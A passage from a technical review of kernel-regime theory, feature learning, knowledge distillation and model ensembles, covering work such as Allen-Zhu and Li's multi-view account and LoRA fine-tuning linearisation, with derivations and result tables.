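Cross-entropy with hard labels removes this protection, because its slope never reaches zero. Take one example with label 1, Θ(x, x) = 1 and an initial logit of zero. In the kernel regime the logit z obeys dz/dt = η/(1 + exp(z)), which gives

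exp(z) + z = ηt + 1

The logit reaches 5 at ηt = 152 and 10 at ηt ≈ 22,000. It grows roughly as the logarithm of time and never converges, so the weights also keep changing. This is consistent with Yu and colleagues' theorem on kernel drift.

In a network with one hidden layer of width m and a smooth activation function, curvature becomes as important as the linear part when the weights have moved a distance of about √m. To give every example a logit of at least z with the correct sign, the weights must move at least z divided by the margin of the initial gradients. We can therefore roughly estimate that the network leaves the kernel regime by the time its logits approach the margin times √m. At a width of 10,000 and a margin of 0.05, that is a logit of 5, which ordinary training reaches. At a margin of 0.5, it is 50, which would take a training time of order exp(50).

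Training on soft labels has a finite optimum. If the teacher gives a class a probability of 99%, the student's logit stops at 4.6, so the weights only have to move a finite distance. Mixing in hard labels moves the optimum but keeps it finite as long as the soft labels still count for something. With 90% hard labels at temperature 1, the target is 99.9% and the logit is 6.9.

Training can take a long time to reach even a finite optimum. Near a target probability p, the slope of the cross-entropy is p(1 − p) times the remaining error in the logit, so a component with eigenvalue λ decays at the rate ηλp(1 − p). For p = 0.99, shrinking the error to 1% of its size takes about 100 times as long as with squared loss. Ji and Zhu multiply the teacher's logits by 0.3, which lowers this target from 0.99 to about 0.8 and speeds up the final approach by a factor of 16.

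### Transformers and fine-tuning

*Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) tracks the kernel of a vision transformer at ten training points over 800 epochs. The kernel changed mostly in the first 50 to 200 epochs and hardly at all afterward. A kernel that settles this way may describe the later training well, but nobody can compute it from the architecture before training, which the infinite-width formulas require.

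Fine-tuning starts from a trained model and usually changes it little, so it seems a better candidate for the kernel regime. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves that the kernel stays stable during fine-tuning if the network is wide enough. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022) tested one language model on 14 tasks with few examples each. Fine-tuning often behaved like a kernel method when the input included a meaningful prompt, though not on every task.

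Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, measured the gap between a fine-tuned model and its linearisation. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million parameters, using LoRA, which trains small additions to selected weight matrices. They also added an adjustable penalty for moving the weights away from their pretrained values. The two tasks were judging whether sentences are grammatical and classifying film reviews as positive or negative. The table shows the divergence between the fine-tuned model's predictions and those of its linearisation.

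| Task | Penalty | Distance moved | Divergence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 0 | 0.96 | 0.21 | 79.7% |
| Grammar | 10 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 79.6% |
| Grammar | 50 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 74.6% |
| Reviews | 0 | 2.52 | 0.54 | 91.6% |
| Reviews | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 93.0% |
| Reviews | 10 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 91.2% |
| Reviews | 50 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 89.3% |

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues conclude that the penalty brings fine-tuning close to its linearisation with little loss of accuracy. The grammar results support this up to a penalty of 10. On the reviews, a penalty of 0.5 cut the distance by almost three quarters without reducing the divergence, and even the strongest penalty left more than half of the divergence. If the figures are averages per example, a divergence of 0.54 is large, close to that between predictions of 97% and 50%. As Liu and colleagues argued for wide networks, a model is not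 guaranteed to be linear just because its weights move little.

Fine-tuning also changes which variation an ensemble can average out. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights start with the same function, except for any new output layer. In LoRA, one factor of each low-rank update starts random and the other starts at zero, so the updates initially leave that function unchanged but give each model a different kernel. In the kernel regime, an ensemble of these models would resemble the centred networks above, and its members would differ mainly in their kernels.

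## Networks that learn features

The bounds for students and ensembles assume a fixed kernel, but an ordinary network's kernel changes during training. Even a very wide network stays in the kernel regime only with a suitable output scale and learning rate.

### Output scale

In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) showed that almost any smooth model, however few parameters it has, can train in the kernel regime if its initial output is zero and its output is multiplied by a large constant. Small changes to the weights are then enough to fit the labels, so the gradients hardly change during training.

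A network with one weight per input coordinate illustrates this:

f(x) = Σ_i (w_i² − w₀²) x_i

Every weight starts at w₀, so the output starts at zero. The tangent kernel is Θ(x, x′) = 4 Σ_i w_i² x_i x′_i. Suppose training has to raise the coefficient of x₁ from 0 to 1, so w₁² must grow by 1. If w₀ = 10, w₁² grows from 100 to 101, and the first coordinate's contribution to the kernel changes by 1%. If w₀ = 0.1, w₁² grows from 0.01 to 1.01, and the contribution becomes 101 times as large. The kernel then depends mainly on the inputs' first coordinate, so the network has learned a feature. This calculation does not depend on the number of weights.

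In a network with one hidden layer of m units, the factor in front of the sum plays the same role. The NTK parameterisation uses 1/√m, while the mean-field parameterisation uses 1/m and a learning rate m times as large. Both networks start with the same kernel. With 10,000 hidden units, however, a typical hidden weight moves by about 0.01 in the NTK network and by about 1 in the mean-field network. Since the weights start with a typical size of 1, the mean-field network's hidden units change substantially at any width.

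### Two kinds of infinite width

Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, extended this comparison to deep networks. They considered every way of scaling the weights, the initial variances and the learning rate by powers of the width, excluding those for which the network diverges or its output never changes. Each remaining scaling has an infinite-width limit that either follows a fixed kernel or learns features, but not both. The theorem covers fully connected networks with a tanh or smoothed ReLU activation, trained for a time that does not grow with the width.

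The default parameterisation in most software leads to a kernel limit. Yang and Hu proposed a modified version, the maximal update parameterisation, in which every layer changes as much as stability allows. They computed its limit for Word2Vec, a method that learns a list of numbers for each word from the words around it. In the kernel limit, these lists stayed essentially random. In the feature-learning limit, the lists for American cities separated from those for states, and finite networks came closer to this limit's performance as they grew wider.

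In the feature-learning limit, the network's output is zero at initialisation and the trained function is not random. Infinitely wide networks of this kind that see the same examples in the same order therefore all learn the same function, and averaging them changes nothing. In the kernel limit, a single centred network already matches an infinite ensemble. Since neither limit gives an ensemble an advantage over one suitably initialised network, any advantage due to feature learning must come from finite width or from training times outside the theorem.

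Finite networks may be close to the feature-learning limit. *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength* (2024) found experimentally that, as width increased, the training curves of strongly feature-learning networks approached their infinite-width limit faster than those of lazy networks.

### A task that defeats every fixed kernel

The one-weight-per-coordinate network also shows how much feature learning can reduce the data needed. Suppose each input has d coordinates, each +1 or −1 at random, and the label is one of them, but the learner does not know which.

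After n examples, any kernel prediction is a weighted sum of the n functions k(x, x₁), …, k(x, x_n). The d possible targets are mutually orthogonal, and each has a mean square of 1. Sums of n fixed functions can capture at most n of the targets' total mean square of d. Averaged over the possible targets, the squared error is therefore at least

1 − n/d

This holds for any kernel, ridge penalty and stopping time. With d = 10,000, a kernel method has an average error of at least 0.9 after 1,000 examples and needs at least 9,900 examples to reach 0.01. Averaging predictions that share the kernel does not help, because the average is also a sum of the same n functions. A perfect teacher does not help either, because the labels are already free of noise.

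The network needs far fewer examples if its weights start small, say at w₀ = 10⁻⁶. Under gradient flow, each w_i² grows at a rate proportional to its own size times the correlation between x_i and the remaining error on the training examples. This correlation starts at 1 for the relevant coordinate. With 1,000 examples, by Hoeffding's inequality, the probability is above 99.99% that every other coordinate has a correlation below 0.2 with the relevant one.

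The squared weight of the relevant coordinate therefore grows exponentially from 10⁻¹² to 0.9. The other coefficients grow at no more than a third of that rate, even allowing for the small errors they introduce, and stay below 10⁻⁸. If training stops when the relevant coefficient reaches 0.9, the squared error is 0.1² = 0.01. Even with a million coordinates, 1,000 examples are enough to reach this error with probability 99.8%, whereas a fixed kernel needs at least 990,000. If the weights start at 10, the same network keeps a nearly fixed kernel and loses its advantage.

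This network suits the task unusually well because it gives each coordinate its own weight. For ordinary networks with one hidden layer, Yang and Hu cite a proof that the mean-field limit can exploit labels that depend on only a few directions of the input, with an error bound independent of the input dimension. The kernel limit cannot exploit this structure. Chizat and colleagues observed a similar difference in an experiment with 100-dimensional inputs and labels from a network with three hidden units. As they widened the student network, its test error stayed close to zero with the factor 1/m, but it generalised poorly with 1/√m.

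The results on photographs are harder to interpret. A wide residual network reached 91.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 56.7% for its linearised version. But the linearised network classified only 55.0% of its training images correctly, so it was far from the converged solution that the kernel formulas describe. Other methods with fixed features reached 82–84%. The gap of 34 points therefore reflects slow training and an unsuitable kernel as well as the lack of feature learning.

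### Ensembles and students with and without feature learning

Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether kernel models reproduce the benefits of ensembles and distillation. Their kernel models were linear, with the initial gradients of finite networks as features. For both kernel models and ordinary networks, they trained ten models from different random initialisations and averaged their outputs. They also trained the sum of the ten as one large model, distilled the ensemble into a single model, and distilled one model into another of the same architecture. The table gives test accuracy.

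| Model | Data | Single | Average of ten | Sum trained jointly | Distilled | Self-distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel, ResNet10-2 | CIFAR-10 | 69.2% | 73.3% | 74.7% | 68.8% | 66.1% |
| Kernel, ResNet10-10 | CIFAR-10 | 76.7% | 80.4% | out of memory | 77.3% | 74.5% |
| Network, ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | 93.7% | 95.0% | 93.1% | 94.6% | 94.2% |
| Network, ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 | 71.7% | 76.9% | 68.9% | 73.7% | 73.1% |

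Averaging helped both kinds of model. Training the sum jointly helped the kernel models even more, as random-feature theory predicts for a single wider model, but with ResNet-34 it gave lower accuracy than training a single network.

The two kinds of model differed more clearly under distillation. Among seven kernel models of this type on CIFAR-10, distillation raised accuracy in two, by at most 0.6 points, and lowered it in five, by up to 4 points. Self-distillation raised accuracy in three and lowered it in four. Both procedures improved on the average single network in all six network architectures. On CIFAR-100, the distilled networks kept between 40% and 84% of the ensemble's gain.

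A kernel student has only its own random features, so it cannot reproduce a function that uses ten different sets of them. An ordinary student can learn new features. But if a single network can learn everything the ensemble has learned, why doesn't it do so from the original labels?

### Wheels and headlights

Allen-Zhu and Li answer that the data offer several ways to recognise each class, which they call views. Suppose a network has to tell cars from cats. It can recognise a car by its wheels or its headlights, and a cat by its eyes or its ears. In each class, 80% of the images show both features, 10% show only the first and 10% only the second.

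The random initial weights favour one feature of each class, say wheels for cars. The network learns to detect wheels and soon classifies 90% of the cars correctly and confidently. Under cross-entropy, these images contribute almost nothing to the gradient. The remaining cars show only headlights, and there are too few of them to teach the network that feature, so it memorises them using random details of each image. Training accuracy reaches 100%, but the network still fails on new cars without visible wheels, so its test accuracy is about 90%.

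Another network is equally likely to favour headlights. The probability that all members of an ensemble favour the same car feature is 6.25% for five networks and 0.2% for ten. Otherwise, the ensemble contains detectors for both features, and the average of enough networks recognises a car by either one.

The ensemble's average also gives a student the information it needs to learn more features. Some cars have headlights that look a little like cat's eyes. A network that recognises cats only by their ears gives these cars no score for "cat", but the ensemble gives them a small one. To match that score, the student has to learn to detect eyes, even though it already classifies every training image correctly. The same account suggests why joint training fails. Once one part of the summed network detects wheels, the loss on most cars is small, so the other parts get little signal to learn to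 detect headlights.

Allen-Zhu and Li prove a version of this for many classes with two features each. Most images are multi-view, meaning that they show both features of their class strongly, and a small share are single-view. Their theorems give these error rates:

| Model | Share of single-view images it gets wrong | Total error if 1% of images are single-view |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 49–51% | about 0.5% |
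| Ensemble | at most 0.1% | at most 0.001% |
| Student of the ensemble | at most 0.1% | at most 0.001% |
| Self-distilled network | at most 26% | at most 0.26% |

Self-distillation works like an ensemble of two networks. The student learns one feature of each class from the labels, and the teacher has independently learned one as well. In half of the classes, the teacher has learned the feature that the student lacks, and distillation can transfer it. The student then lacks a feature in only the other half of the classes, where it fails on half of the single-view images, or a quarter of all single-view images.

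The proof is for orthogonal features and a network with one hidden convolutional layer and a smoothed ReLU activation. The theorem does not cover the infinite-width limits because the number of hidden units per class is at most the number of classes. The required ensemble size grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of classes. The self-distillation result also requires a class's two features to be about equally strong.

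### How strong the evidence is

The kernel models were much less accurate than the networks, and their finite width gave each of them a different random kernel. Infinitely wide kernel models would not have these differences, but with squared loss and an exact fit to the labels, a student would still gain nothing from copying an ensemble. Both the finite experiment and the infinite-width formula therefore suggest that a fixed kernel cannot explain the gains of real students, but neither shows that multiple views are the right explanation.

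The comparison also favours Allen-Zhu and Li's conclusion because the accuracy listed for a single model is the best of ten runs for the kernel models but the average for the networks. Distillation may therefore improve on a typical kernel model in some cases where it appears to do nothing. For example, the 0.6-point gain for ResNet10-10 is measured against the best run.

The same problem affects their experiments on artificial data. When the inputs came from a normal distribution or a mixture of several, averaging hardly ever improved on the best of ten networks. They take this as evidence that ensembles need data with special structure. But the accuracy of single networks typically varied with a standard deviation of 0.5 to 1 points, so the best of ten would be about 0.8 to 1.5 points above their mean. Comparing against the best network could therefore hide a modest benefit from averaging.

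Allen-Zhu and Li also argue that ensembles of real networks do not work by reducing variance, because the accuracy of individual networks hardly varies. On CIFAR-100, its standard deviation was only 0.2 to 0.4 points. This rules out the idea that some networks train badly and others well, but predictions for individual images can still vary between networks. In the example with cars, every network has the same accuracy, yet half of them fail on any given car that shows only headlights. The formula for the error of an average, squared bias plus 1/N times the variance, holds for independent networks of any kind. Feature learning changes the source of the variance and allows one student to learn the features that the averaged networks learned separately.

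To find evidence that photographs have multiple views, Allen-Zhu and Li divided the channels of a trained network's intermediate output into eight groups and trained eight networks, each on one group. In one of these tests on CIFAR-100, the accuracy of single networks fell from 76.1% with all the channels to 69.2% with an eighth of them, while the ensemble's fell only from 79.6% to 78.2%. Different channels therefore contain overlapping information about the class. The ensemble's members together still received all the channels, so the test does not show that networks with the same inputs learn different features.

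Another experiment tests the theory more closely by averaging distilled students. If the students have learned most of the ensemble's features, they should differ less from each other than ordinary networks do, so averaging them should help less. On CIFAR-100, averaging ten students of the same ensemble raised accuracy by 0.7 to 2.1 points, compared with 3.2 to 5.2 points for the original networks. The smaller gain is consistent with the theory, but averaging still helped, so the students had not all learned the same complete set of features. The theory may also not be the explanation, because any procedure that gives networks the same detailed targets might make them more alike.

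Allen-Zhu and Li argue that linear classifiers and low-degree polynomials cannot learn their artificial data. They only conjecture that kernel methods cannot learn it efficiently, so the theorem does not prove that networks have an advantage over kernel methods.

### Agreement with the teacher

These results are consistent with Ji and Zhu's bound, which limits how often a student disagrees with its teacher. The ResNet10-10 kernel student and the ResNet-34 student on CIFAR-100 were each 3.1 points less accurate than their ensembles, so each must have disagreed with its teacher on at least 3.1% of the test images. Yet the ResNet-34 student gained two points over a typical network trained on labels, while the kernel student gained almost nothing over the best one. The bound does not involve the label-trained network, so it cannot predict this difference in gains.

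The bound also assumes that the student is expressive enough, which may not be true of a narrow kernel model whose teacher combines ten other random kernels.

If a student is 1.5 percentage points more accurate than its teacher, the two must disagree on at least 1.5% of inputs. *On the Generalization of Knowledge Distillation* derives a related limit for the generalisation gap. When the teacher's gap is large, the student's can be much smaller only if the two training processes diverge substantially. Close imitation therefore limits how much better or worse a student can be than its teacher.

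### Distillation with different amounts of data

Lanzillotta and colleagues looked for feature learning in their study of distillation and dataset size. For each network, they computed the inner products between the last hidden layer's responses to pairs of images, then measured how similar these were in student and teacher. Distilled image classifiers resembled their teachers more than students trained on labels did, especially when they had little data. On small fractions of CIFAR-10, students distilled from different initialisations also resembled each other more than any other pair of networks.

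The students had access to the teacher's outputs but not its hidden layers. In the kernel limit, the students' hidden layers would keep their initial inner products whatever the targets, so this alignment is direct evidence that distillation changes a student's features. The alignment is consistent with Allen-Zhu and Li's theory but does not identify separate views. The teacher was also trained on more images than the students, so distillation could give them better features as well as different ones.

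On CIFAR-100, distillation helped most with a tenth of the training set. The improvement was smaller with 2% of the images (10 points) and with 40% (9 points). Students that agreed more with their teachers on test images tended to gain more, though agreement was never complete. When students had more data than the teacher, training on the true labels eventually became better than distillation, as one would expect if the teacher's errors limit a student that imitates it.

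In language models, distillation again helped when data were scarce, but the distilled students' hidden layers were often less similar to the teacher's than those of label-trained students. Feature alignment therefore cannot be the general explanation for this benefit. In two of three comparisons between teachers of different sizes, distillation saved data but needed more computation than label training to reach the same performance.

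### Ensembles of language models

In a larger test, Kim and colleagues trained language models on 200 million tokens, or pieces of text, and tuned the weight decay for each model size. Extrapolating from models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, they estimated that a single model's loss would approach 3.43 as its size grew without limit. They estimated that averaging more and more models of 300 million parameters would instead bring the loss toward 3.34, and an ensemble of only three was already below 3.43. By contrast, random-feature theory with a tuned penalty predicts that one large model should do better than an ensemble.

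A single distilled model of 300 million parameters had a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best model of that size trained without a teacher and 3.32 for the eight-model ensemble used as its teacher. The student trained on the original text mixed with text that the ensemble generated. In Allen-Zhu and Li's theorem, by contrast, the student trains only on the original inputs.

Kim and colleagues cite the multi-view theory as an explanation, but measurements of loss cannot show which features each model learned. They also found that changing only the order of the training data gave most of the benefit of an ensemble. This suggests that the models were not in the kernel regime, where networks trained to full convergence with squared loss from the same starting weights would end up identical whatever the order. However, language models are not trained to full convergence, so incomplete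 training could also contribute to the benefit.

The best members for a large ensemble were trained for longer and with less weight decay than the best single model, which fits both accounts. Kim and colleagues suggest that overfitting may help the members learn different views. In kernel theory, each member of a large ensemble also needs a weaker penalty than a single model, because averaging already removes much of the variance.

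### When feature learning makes ensembles less useful

Feature learning does not always create the variety that makes an ensemble useful. In Atanasov and colleagues' polynomial task, stronger feature learning reduced the variance between initialisations, and more training data was needed before that variance accounted for half of the error. For intermediate amounts of data, feature-learning networks beat the infinite-width kernel, and averaging improved them less than it improved lazy networks.

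The target in that task depends on a single direction of the input, so all networks that learn features should tend to find the same one. The multi-view theory would also predict little benefit from averaging here, because there is only one feature to learn. But lazy networks also gained more from averaging than feature-learning networks did on CIFAR. The size of an ensemble's gain is therefore a poor test of whether feature learning caused it, and a better test is whether a single student can keep the gain.

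Atanasov and colleagues also found that kernel regression with a network's final kernel had almost the same error as the trained network, even when the kernel had changed a great deal during training. Kernel formulas can thus remain useful after feature learning, but only once someone has trained the network and measured its kernel, so they cannot predict which features the network will learn.

Stronger feature learning does not always improve a single network either. *Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting* (2026) studies a parameter that controls the strength of feature learning and finds a trade-off, so the best value depends on the data. Intermediate strengths tend to generalise best in practice. Comparing only a network in the kernel regime with one that has very strong feature learning can therefore miss the best setting.

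### Other tasks and other explanations

The benefit of varied features may not show up on the original task. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes experiments by Zhang and Bottou (2023) in which a large network and an ensemble with the same total number of parameters performed similarly on data like their training data. But the ensemble did substantially better when the researchers trained a new linear classifier on the existing features for a related task. This suggests that the ensemble had learned useful features that the original task did not require.

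Dern and colleagues conclude from random-feature theory that ensembles offer no meaningful advantage over larger single models on any test distribution. Zhang and Bottou retrained the last layer, whereas Dern and colleagues compared the original predictions, so the two results do not directly conflict. But the theory uses fixed random features, so it cannot account for useful features that some networks learn and others miss.

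Xie and colleagues offer a rival account, in which distillation speeds up training without changing the result. They also proved this for a simple model that learns features. Its student approximates a matrix M by xxᵀ, where x is a vector. The teacher is a more detailed approximation that keeps only the r largest eigenvalues of M. Gradient descent finds the same best x, up to sign, whether the student is trained to match M or the teacher. Under certain conditions on the eigenvalues and the size of the matrix, it converges faster with the teacher, because the teacher leaves out the weaker patterns that slow training.

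Even when a student learns features, distillation may therefore not change the solution it reaches. In the matrix problem, the original target already determines the best solution, and gradient descent finds it. In Allen-Zhu and Li's model, many networks fit the labels perfectly with different features, and the teacher's soft labels help determine which one the student learns. Xie and colleagues cite an experiment by Busbridge and colleagues (2025) that fits this distinction. Given enough data, students of well-chosen teachers did no better than the same models trained directly on the true labels.
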